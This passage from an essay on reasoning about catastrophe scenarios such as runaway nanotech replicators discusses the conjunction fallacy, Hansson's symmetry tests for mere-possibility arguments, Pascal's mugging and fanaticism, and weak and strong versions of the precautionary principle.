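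Later experiments mostly confirm the effect but find it to be smaller. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the error rates above 80% partly to flaws in the original design, and puts the rate at around 50% or lower without them. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small payments for correct answers reduced the errors, and that letting people consult one another reduced them greatly. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) gave the Linda problem to 82 British students, and only 37% got it wrong. In their next experiment, 130 students judged the statements twice. 19% made the error when they knew only Linda's name, and 45% did after reading the description. The error rate rose by similar amounts for three other characters.

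The effect also depends on the story. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 Americans how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a label, showing each person only one label. The average answer was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". For James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, the averages were 18.4 for "Republicans" and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists", so adding the fitting detail didn't raise the estimate. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found the Linda effect again in 2,058 Americans, both the first time they did the task and when they repeated it some weeks later.

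The experiments in which each person sees only one version matter most here, because people who hear a catastrophe story rarely hear the plain version beside it. Without that comparison, they may not notice that the rule applies, even if they know it.

Detail is still useful. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a forecast of 6 to 9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3 to 12%, although it is more likely to be wrong. A precise story is also easier to challenge. Freitas gave a figure for waste heat that Finney could dispute, while Drexler's original warning included no such figure.

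### Imagination, lists and dread

A story also makes people imagine the outcome, and imagining an outcome can by itself make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely, although neither had learned anything new about the election.

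Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Students who pictured themselves with headaches and aching muscles thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Students who had to picture vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. People may therefore underrate a danger because it is hard to picture. Grey goo is easier to picture than a microbe that slowly changes the chemistry of soil, but this has no bearing on which is more likely.

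Listing an event's parts can also make the event seem more likely. Under the support theory that Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Students estimated, on average, that 58% of American deaths were from natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. The true figure was 92%, so splitting the category brought people closer to the truth. For unnatural deaths, listing accidents and homicide separately raised the estimate from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of 8%. A long list of ways a replicator could escape may similarly remind people of real dangers they had overlooked, or it may inflate an estimate that was already too high.

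Strong feelings can make people ignore probability almost completely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in 2002. Among his examples is an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. To avoid a possible loss of $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. Sunstein warned that governments may regulate remote dangers heavily because the public finds them terrifying.

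It can be rational to act on a small chance of an enormous loss, but the size of the chance still matters. A precaution that would remove the whole risk is worth a thousand times as much against a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction as against a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who has just read a frightening account may feel equally strongly about both risks.

### Steps and routes

Suppose a catastrophe story has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of

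0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

Although every step is likely, the story is probably false. Sceptics often do this calculation, and it is a good answer to someone who finds the story convincing because each step is. But it gives the probability of one particular story, when people usually want to know the probability of the disaster. Suppose there are five independent routes to the disaster, each with a probability of only 10%. The chance that at least one of them leads there is

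1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one story and ignores other possible stories can therefore be as wrong as a believer who has heard only one story. With five independent stories like the seven-step one, the chance that at least one would come true is 69%.

Tversky and Kahneman note that people who judge by scenarios see outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, as more likely than equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A laboratory's plan for containing a replicator is a series of steps that will each probably work, while an escape could happen in many unlikely ways. A reassuring story can therefore mislead people for the same reason as a frightening one.

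Multiplying the steps is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps for granted:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose engineers have a one in ten chance of designing a replicator that wastes little energy, and a one in ten chance of designing one that needs little sulphur. The chance of both would be 1% if the two were independent, but the same skill helps with both. If engineers who have solved the energy problem have a 60% chance of solving the sulphur problem too, the chance of both is 6%. Dependence can also lower the combined chance of two events. For example, a replicator that has already devastated one region is more likely to meet a determined defence in the next.

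The results are sensitive to small disagreements about each step. At 90% per step, the seven-step story has a probability of 48%, and at 70%, 8%. The results also depend on how finely the critic divides the story. A critic who splits each of the seven steps in two and again gives every step 80% arrives at 4%, although nothing about the danger has changed. To be consistent with the original estimate, the critic should have given each half-step about 89%.

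If five routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 10%, the probability that at least one happens is between 10% and 50%. It is about 10% if all five depend on somebody building a free-living replicator and follow almost automatically once somebody does. It is 50% if no two can happen together. It is 41% if the routes are independent, but five versions of Drexler's story with different laboratories and villains are not independent.

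### When the "if" disappears

A story can also gain credibility through careless wording. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises ethical writing about nanotechnology for sentences that begin with a merely possible invention and end with a consequence that demands action now. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some enthusiasts accuse anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder, as though it were already certain to succeed. Someone who asks how the world should police the coming grey goo has likewise skipped the question of whether anyone can make it.

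The philosopher Nordmann contrasts this with the debate about global warming. People in that debate first asked whether the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people waste on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that relieve tremors and can alter a patient's mood. Hansson makes a similar complaint in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* and adds that personality changes are a well-known side effect of several kinds of brain surgery.

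Hansson quotes and rejects two defences of speculation. Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff argue that a sufficiently disruptive technology deserves attention even if it is only a remote possibility, just as a policy with a slight chance of starting a devastating war would. They also point out that people once thought telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers impossible or impractical, and suggest treating most such possibilities as reasonable until someone proves otherwise. But their list contains only successes, and a fair count would include failures such as perpetual motion machines and polywater, which also had believers.

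Rebecca Roache argues from expected value that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is still the best course. Roache's example is the lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider because of an "extremely slim chance" that it would destroy the Earth. The argument treats the disaster as unlikely throughout. Its weakness is that an extremely slim chance could mean one in a million or one in a trillion trillion, which call for very different amounts of preparation.

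In *Speculating about technology in ethics*, Maslen (2015) defends speculation within limits. Imagining a perfectly safe pill that abolishes fatigue can clarify what a surgeon owes to a patient, and Nordmann does not object to thought experiments of this kind either. But the imagined pill cannot settle what surgeons should do about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and affects people differently. The more an ethicist has to invent about a technology, the less the conclusions can guide practice. By the same standard, a story about a machine that eats everything can show why replication matters, but a laboratory cannot use it to decide which bacteria to avoid.

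Some of Nordmann's own examples now look less incredible. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer two bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. The minutes of a workshop suggested that, at this rate, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020, and Nordmann cited this as a typical case of dropping the "if". In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, slightly less than half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, though not by much. The implant detects attempts to move the mouth, so it is still far from reading thoughts, a distinction Nordmann insists on. Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence within 50 years.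 Few people would now call that possibility remote. There may have been little evidence for either forecast at the time, but that was not a good reason to ignore them, because there was little evidence against them either.

Replicators also weaken the case for waiting. Nordmann writes approvingly of ethicists who waited until nanotechnology presented a real problem, which turned out to be the toxicity of very small particles. Waiting works for a problem that grows slowly or stays where it is, but a runaway replicator would grow quickly and spread. Nordmann is still right to demand that people examine the "if", and they can begin before the technology exists.

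### Bad reasons for dismissing a story

People also reject stories because they sound like science fiction. John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* features a program called a "tapeworm" that spreads through a computer network and cannot be stopped. Researchers at Xerox later borrowed the word "worm" for their programs that moved between computers, and in 1988 Morris released his worm on the internet. Kurt Vonnegut's ocean-freezing ice resembled polywater just as closely, but polywater turned out not to exist. Novelists choose their plots for drama, so an idea's appearance in a novel is not evidence for or against it.

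The teller's character also doesn't affect whether the mechanism would work. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised graphs that show technological progress continually accelerating. Nordmann remarks in a footnote that readers would trust the graphs less if all they knew about Kurzweil was that he believed he had aged only two years in sixteen. That belief might be a good reason to check the data, but it has no effect on whether the graphs are accurate. Nordmann's better objection, in the same footnote, is that historians of technology consider the graphs a crude simplification of a complicated history.

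A teller's interests do matter when listeners have to take something on trust, such as an unpublished experiment or an estimate that nobody else can reproduce. Those interests can lead someone to exaggerate a danger or to understate it. Drexler was promoting the technology whose dangers he described, and the bomb designers at Los Alamos had strong reasons to hope that their bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In both cases, the useful response was to check the physics.

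### Taking a story apart

The first step in checking a story is to list its steps, and this alone makes people reason better. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, 31% made the mistake. When they also gave their answers as numbers of men out of 100, 11% did. Marshall and Meins found that asking people to think aloud reduced their errors about characters such as Linda, but not their errors about games with poker chips.

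The next task is to mark what is known about each step. For the version of grey goo that destroys the biosphere within hours, the list might look like this:

| Step | What is known |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds a machine that can copy itself from simple materials | Cells do this, but no artificial machine does |
| The machine can live on plants and other wild matter | Bacteria can, but nobody has designed a machine that could |
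| Outdoors, each machine leaves more than one successful copy on average | Unknown for machines, and most organisms that arrive in a new place fail |
| It copies itself without producing too much heat | Disputed: Freitas assumed 100 million joules per kilogram, while Drexler thought 0.1 million possible in theory |
| Somebody releases it in a great many places at once | A manufacturer would have no reason to, but a saboteur might |
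| Defences fail | Likely if nobody has prepared them, since there would be only hours to respond |

The weakest step is the one least likely to happen even if all the earlier steps have happened. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, it is the step with the least evidence behind it. Here it is probably the fourth step, because the fast version needs machines far more efficient than any that engineers know how to design.

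The last task is to say what observation would disprove that step. If engineers built molecular assembly arms and found that they always released about as much energy as Freitas's 100 million joules per kilogram, for a physical reason that no design could avoid, the fast version would be impossible. A slower version could still be true and would need its own list. Engineers could run this test without building a replicator, because the arms would not have to copy themselves.

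## When is a mere possibility a reason to act?

Sometimes the weakest step of a catastrophe story is one that nobody will be able to test for years. Until then, the people who fear the disaster can only say that it could happen. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a practical conclusion from that alone. The negative form is a warning:

A can lead to B.  
B would be bad.  
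Therefore, do not do A.

In the positive form, B would be good, and the conclusion is to do A. If A is developing nanotechnology, the bad B might be a device that controls people's minds, and the good B might be a device that clears blocked arteries.

An argument from a mere possibility can be sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him to stop because it might be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, since he gives up nothing by doing so. Hansson contrasts this with an argument for stopping research on tiny devices that would carry a drug to the organ that needs it, because they might prove poisonous after many years of use. That argument is much weaker, because the devices might also treat diseases better than existing drugs do.

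But anyone can invent as many of these arguments as they like. Almost any action could set off a quarrel that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Michael King and two colleagues, whom Hansson quotes, remark that a newly synthesised chemical might conceivably start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer, but that it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis for that reason. Nobody can consider every such possibility, so people tend to consider the ones somebody has mentioned or the ones that suit their existing opinions. If only one side of a dispute has money or passion, the public may hear only possibilities that support that side.

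Evidence can make a possible harm a stronger reason to act. Scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers early, so a smoker cannot dismiss the danger by replying that newspapers have also said eggs, meat and milk can kill. Nobody has figures like that for a machine that does not exist, so Hansson proposes two tests that work without them.

### Two tests of symmetry

In the test of alternative effects, the critic looks for an opposite result of the same action:

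Suppose a technology could lead to a catastrophe, but could also lead to a benefit that is no less plausible. If achieving the benefit is at least as urgent as avoiding the catastrophe, then the possibility of the catastrophe is no reason to avoid the technology.

Brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also restore disabled people's use of their limbs. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence, which could make war less likely if each side knew what the other was doing. Someone worried about the robots can reply that terrorists could use them too, and a critic can answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not decide which side is right, but the exchange is still useful because both have to say more exactly what they fear or hope for.

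Hansson counts B′ as "no less plausible" even when nobody can tell whether B or B′ is more plausible. This avoids the need to estimate probabilities, but it also makes the condition easy to meet for a technology people know very little about. The condition about urgency is much harder to meet when B is the end of human life. Cheaper goods would not be enough, and B′ would have to be something like preventing a different extinction.

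In the test of alternative causes, the critic asks whether avoiding A would make any difference:

Suppose A can lead to B, and B would be bad. If B, or something equally bad, is at least as plausible without A, then the possibility of B is no reason to avoid A.

Nearly any useful invention would widen the gap between people who have it and people who don't, including the inventions that would get the money if nanotechnology did not, so this gap is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular. Similarly, nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology. Until somebody outlines how either would do it, that hope is a reason to fund research in general, not to prefer nanotechnology.

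Hansson's best example is Andrew Wakefield's claim, in a 1998 article based on falsified data, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Scientists cannot prove that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child. But they have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. That leaves a mere possibility, and it is equally possible that autism comes from skipping ropes, merry-go-rounds or strawberry ice cream. It is also equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism, so the claim fails both tests.

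### The pencil objection

A person told that nobody can rule out a catastrophe from replicators may reply that nobody can rule out one from dropping a pencil either. It would be absurd to stop dropping pencils for that reason, so the objector concludes that it is no reason to stop building replicators.

The objector is right that "you cannot exclude it" proves nothing on its own, but wrong to treat the two cases as alike. The test of alternative causes distinguishes them. If a pencil could somehow destroy the world by falling, it could just as well do so by staying on the desk, since nobody can name anything that makes the fall more dangerous. One reader made the same point online about typing QWERTYUIOP, which might conceivably cause vast suffering in some other world but might just as well prevent it.

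Building a free-living machine that eats plants and copies itself would create a risk that not building it avoids. The machine might overrun the biosphere by a known mechanism, since bacteria already feed on organic matter and multiply. A person can therefore accept the argument about the machine without accepting the argument about the pencil, which shows no such difference between acting and not acting.

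The reasons for thinking a pencil is safe are also much harder to overturn. In a comment on Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a reader illustrates this with the danger of being impaled by a pink unicorn. Nobody has ever seen a unicorn, there is no reason to expect one now, and most people avoid being impaled even by horned animals that do exist. Several simple arguments support the same conclusion, so a mistake in one hardly matters. People have also dropped pencils an enormous number of times, while the first free-living machine would have no track record.

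The objection works better against a vague fear. Someone who says that nanotechnology might have some terrible effect, but names no mechanism, has given no reason to think the world would be safer if engineers worked on something else.

### Five steps for two technologies

In 2011 Hansson included the two tests in a five-step procedure: look for possibilities that support different choices, evaluate them scientifically, apply the symmetry tests, judge how serious the remaining arguments are, and choose a course that people could defend afterwards. The drug-carrying devices and the free-living machine illustrate the procedure.

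Drug carriers might slowly poison people, or they might improve treatment. A self-replicating machine might destroy the biosphere, but it might also be useful, for example for digesting spilled oil. A ban could also do harm by pushing the work into secret laboratories. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, favours great caution about molecular nanotechnology but warns that well-meaning people who are too cautious might have no defences against others who are not.

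Scientific evaluation can then refute a possibility or make it more specific. Trials on animals and patients would detect many kinds of poisoning by drug carriers, leaving mainly the effects that take decades to appear. For nanotechnology, the evaluation changes what A stands for. A molecular factory of the kind Phoenix and Drexler proposed would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need purified raw materials, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* calls a foraging replicator difficult to design and mostly useless, but capable of serious damage if anyone built one. The rest of the argument therefore excludes most of nanotechnology and concerns only a self-contained machine that finds its own food.

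The fear that drug carriers slowly poison patients now fails both tests of symmetry, because better treatment is at least as plausible and any drug used instead might also have late effects. That would change if chemists found a specific reason for the fear, such as particles that build up in the liver. The argument against the foraging machine still holds, because digesting oil is less urgent than keeping the biosphere, and factories that cannot forage would supply most of the goods people want from molecular machines. The possibility of secret laboratories is a real objection to a ban that nobody enforces, though it gives no one a reason to build the machine.

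Hansson uses three marks to judge how serious a surviving argument is: novelty, no limit in space or time, and interference with a complex system that is in balance. Drug carriers are fairly new and act on the human body, which is a complex system, but the harm would be limited to the patients who took them. LSE's *Risky Business* explains why such a limit matters with the example of crossing a road. The worst outcome is being hit by a car, which is terrible but cannot spread. The foraging machine has all three marks, since it would be unlike anything in nature, could spread everywhere and would disrupt the ecosystems it fed on.

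These marks are evidence about how bad a surprise could be, but they are weak evidence about how likely it is. Polywater had all three, and only scientific evaluation ruled out the danger. Hansson sees no obvious reason why anyone should have singled it out from the many chemical doomsday stories people could invent. That seems too harsh for 1969, when chemists believed they had made polywater and Donahoe had proposed a way for it to spread.

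The last step is hypothetical retrospection. Decision-makers imagine the main ways things could turn out and look for an option they could defend in all of them, given what they knew when they chose it. Developing drug carriers with careful trials and long follow-up is such an option. If late poisoning appeared, the developers could show that they had watched for it, whereas it would be hard to explain to dying patients why a vague worry had stopped the research. For molecular machines, the defensible course is to allow the factories but not build anything that forages. People lose little by this if a foraging machine would have been harmless, but if it destroyed the biosphere, its builders could not defend having built it, even if nobody survived to question them.

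People will disagree about what they could defend, so the procedure does not produce a single answer. They also need to repeat it when the evidence changes. In the early 1980s, to keep HIV out of transfusions, countries all over the world banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, though a waiting period still helped because the tests can miss recent infections. Quite a few countries cut the ban to 12 months, but Hansson noted in 2020 that many others had kept the lifelong ban, which made donors scarcer without protecting anyone.

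### Pascal's mugging

Symmetry tests let people set aside a possibility when its opposite is about as plausible. Someone who calculates expected values cannot always do this, because a tiny difference in plausibility may matter if the stakes are large enough.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of eternal happiness is worth more than every earthly pleasure. A standard reply resembles the test of alternative effects: there might also be a god who admits only atheists to heaven, and one infinite reward cancels the other. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky found a version with finite stakes that is harder to cancel. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated operations:

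3↑3 = 3³ = 27  
3↑↑3 = 3^(3³) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987  
3↑↑↑3 = a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high

With four arrows the number is far larger. On one common way of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis becomes less likely as its shortest full description gets longer. This makes the stranger's threat very improbable, but adding an arrow lengthens the description only slightly while vastly increasing the number of victims, so the stakes can always be made large enough to outweigh the low probability. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that would act on this calculation and pay, whereas most people would dismiss the threat and keep their money.

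Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with numbers that fit on a page. A mugger without a gun asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day to him, and offers to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

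and Pascal, who believes in maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even if that tendency is slight, multiplying it by the number of possible victims gives an overwhelming reason to pay. The mugger also doesn't need to claim magic powers. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint of beer and argues from realistic claims about the distant future, which imply that any everyday action has a tiny chance of making a difference.

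### Three uncomfortable choices

Refusing to pay looks easy, but it is surprisingly hard to find a general rule that permits it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. After that he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but works with a probability of

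0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ < 10⁻²¹

and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. A ranking is *reckless* if any sure thing, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain. Someone who ranks gambles this way ends up with the devil's last ticket. A ranking is *timid* if at some point no increase in the reward, however vast, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A timid person refuses one of the swaps, although it looks as good as the others. A ranking is *non-transitive* if A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C, so each swap can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first.

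The same choice between recklessness and timidity arises with losses. A reckless government would accept any certain loss to remove any chance, however small, of a sufficiently larger one. A timid government would sometimes refuse to make a possible disaster vastly smaller if doing so made it very slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for losses than for gains.

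Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless answer. It describes a donor who could spend $2,000 on bednets against malaria, which would certainly save one life, or on research with a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better choice even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Nearly everyone's intuition is against this, but intuition is unreliable about small probabilities. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Rejecting fanaticism also has strange results, such as making the better of two options today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this last argument against two later critics.

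Beckstead and Thomas's best objection to recklessness comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every outcome is finite. A reckless player would therefore rather give back any winnings and try again. This makes the gamble better than every result it could have, which is hard to make sense of. A practical objection, raised by one reader of Yudkowsky's post, is that anyone could control a person who reasoned this way by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers.

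A second group of philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton, who recently defended the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. It gives an immediate reason to refuse the mugger, but its results can depend on how finely people divide up the possible outcomes. Ten more years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and ignoring all of them would make the ten years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes, both best and worst, except to break ties. Even then, a very slightly higher chance of creating one life can count as better than a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, if the threshold lies between the two probabilities.

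Ignoring very small risks is also a problem when people use a technology many times, because the risks add up. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a million, and laboratories carry out ten million experiments, each with an independent one in ten million chance of disaster. The regulator would approve every experiment, although the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The regulator can avoid this by judging the whole programme at once, but somebody then has to decide which experiments count as one programme.

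Another response is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If no amount of extra life could be worth more than 10¹⁰ happy days to Pascal, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a millionth of a day, and he could refuse it. The drawback is that differences between outcomes near the limit hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas ask what to choose on the toss of a coin if heads brings either 10¹⁰ or 10⁸⁰ years of happy life, and tails brings an hour of misery, plus one second for anyone who chose the longer life. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, avoiding that extra second matters more than living 10⁷⁰ times as long. A limit on losses is even harder to believe in, because one more person's suffering seems just as bad after a billion others have suffered.

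The remaining proposal is to lower the probability as the claimed stakes grow. When the mugger in Bostrom's story first offers money, Pascal gives him perhaps one chance in a thousand of returning with ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of returning with 2,000 times as much, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a general version, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of N others, so the initial probability of being one of them should shrink roughly in proportion as N grows, which cancels out the growth in the stakes.

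Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also lead people to dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously. A biologist who has made a dangerous replicator could really endanger eight billion people. If the starting odds are one in eight billion, only very strong evidence can make the danger credible, and counting future generations could make that almost impossible. The penalty is most convincing when the only evidence for the stakes is somebody's word, as with the mugger. It is least convincing when the stakes follow from something people can check, such as the size of the world's population.

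According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks that people who doubt fanaticism should leave some of these gambles unranked, so that taking the long shot is neither rationally required nor rationally forbidden.

### One per cent is not a mugging

These puzzles matter only when the probability is extremely small and the stakes are extremely large. Critics of precaution sometimes use the word "mugging" for any small chance of catastrophe, which is a mistake. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths depends on the probability as follows:

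| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 |
| One in a billion | 8 |
| One in 10 quadrillion (Bostrom's mugger) | Less than one millionth |

A 1% chance that everyone dies justifies spending a great deal on prevention, even without an unusual theory of value. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities would still count one in a hundred, and a limit on value would have to be implausibly low to make eight billion deaths negligible. People already wear seat belts and buy fire insurance because of smaller chances than this. Even a one-in-a-million chance would justify a substantial effort. Pascal's mugger relies on a probability so small that the death of everyone now alive comes to almost nothing in expectation, so he has to promise far larger stakes.

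Even a probability of 1% needs a basis. People who say that a story must have "at least a 1% chance" because they cannot refute it are basing that number only on their ignorance, and they could assign the same number to each of a hundred incompatible stories.

Even when a threat is large, any one person may have only a small chance of making a difference. If a million people share equally in work that would lower a 1% risk to 0.5%, each of them lowers it on average by only five in a billion. The work still isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because together they prevent 40 million deaths in expectation. Dismissing every share as too small to count would mean ignoring that combined benefit.

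### When nobody can give a number

For many catastrophe stories, any probability would be little more than a guess. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn point out in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that decision-makers often have good reason to act before scientists can supply probabilities. They have to decide whether to make up a rough figure in the meantime.

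Tomasik thinks regulators should estimate the probability of harm even when the evidence is limited. Suppose that, after one preliminary study of each, pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer and pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise would have to treat them alike. Tomasik would instead give A a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and B a 0.4 chance. These figures are somewhat arbitrary, but in his view less so than assuming the worst, which amounts to giving both pesticides a probability of 1.

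The danger is that people forget how rough the figure was. Hansson's *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016) describes an influential American report of 1975 that predicted one reactor meltdown in every 20,000 years of operation. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten meltdowns, or one every 1,500 reactor-years. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 13, even though engineers had designed the reactors themselves and were already operating them. An estimate for a self-evolving replicator that nobody has built could be wrong by far more. There is also at least one study of each of Tomasik's pesticides, but none of such a replicator.

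It can help to start from the decision and work out how large the probability would have to be. Suppose that giving up foraging machines would do as much harm, through lost benefits, as 8,000 deaths, and would remove the whole danger that they might kill eight billion people. The restriction is then worth its price if the probability of that disaster is above

8,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = one in a million

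People can use this figure without knowing the exact probability, as they only have to judge whether the evidence supports a value below one in a million. For a new kind of replicator, that would take a strong safety argument. If the restriction did a thousand times as much harm, the threshold would be one in a thousand, and a reasonable person might well doubt that the probability was that high.

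Someone who used only this method would still have to pay the mugger, because with large enough stakes the threshold falls below any probability that a person can confidently assign. The symmetry tests therefore have to come first. For example, never dropping a pencil would be a small sacrifice compared with eight billion lives, so even a minute probability of preventing the disaster would meet the threshold, but holding on to the pencil doesn't make the disaster less likely.

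## Can a precautionary principle guide action without contradicting itself?

Few officials have time to run symmetry tests and work out thresholds for every new technology. A general rule would spare them this work, and since the 1980s international environmental agreements have often included some version of such a rule, the precautionary principle.

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that the many versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure. The damage condition describes the kind of harm that matters. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence is needed that an activity could cause that harm. The remedy is what people should do when both conditions hold.

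The Rio Declaration of 1992 fills in these parts with mild terms, and the Wingspread Statement uses stronger ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the Wingspread Statement came out of a 1998 meeting where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists tried to define the principle. In *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, Clarke (2009) compares three wordings. The strictest comes from a 1994 European conference called Seas at Risk.

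| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rio** | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | There is a threat, but no full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| **Wingspread** | Harm to the environment or human health | There is a threat, but scientists have not fully established cause and effect | Take precautionary measures, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
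| **Seas at Risk** | A sufficiently serious worst case | Even a small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

Philosophers call Rio a weak version of the principle and Seas at Risk a strong one. A government worried about Drexler's foraging robots could comply with Rio by paying for a study, but Seas at Risk would require it to stop the work, whatever the benefits. Wingspread is often considered a strong version, but Clarke points out that this depends on what the burden of proof requires. If engineers only have to show that the robots' benefits would probably exceed their costs, Wingspread requires no more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If they have to show that there is no risk of serious harm, it is as strict as Seas at Risk.

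Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology drew a similar distinction in 2003 with grey goo in mind. In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, the "strict form" of the principle requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk, and would clearly prohibit research that might lead to grey goo. The "active form" requires people to look for less risky alternatives and take responsibility for the remaining risks. Treder rejected the strict form because inaction is risky too. Pressing problems might go unsolved, less responsible people might develop the technology first, and the world might then understand it too poorly to respond. Under the active form, the Center proposed a single development programme, with widespread but restricted use of the results. Someone who thought a permanent ban was enforceable could use the same form to argue for one, so most of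 the disagreement is about what is feasible.

### A rule that forbids both choices

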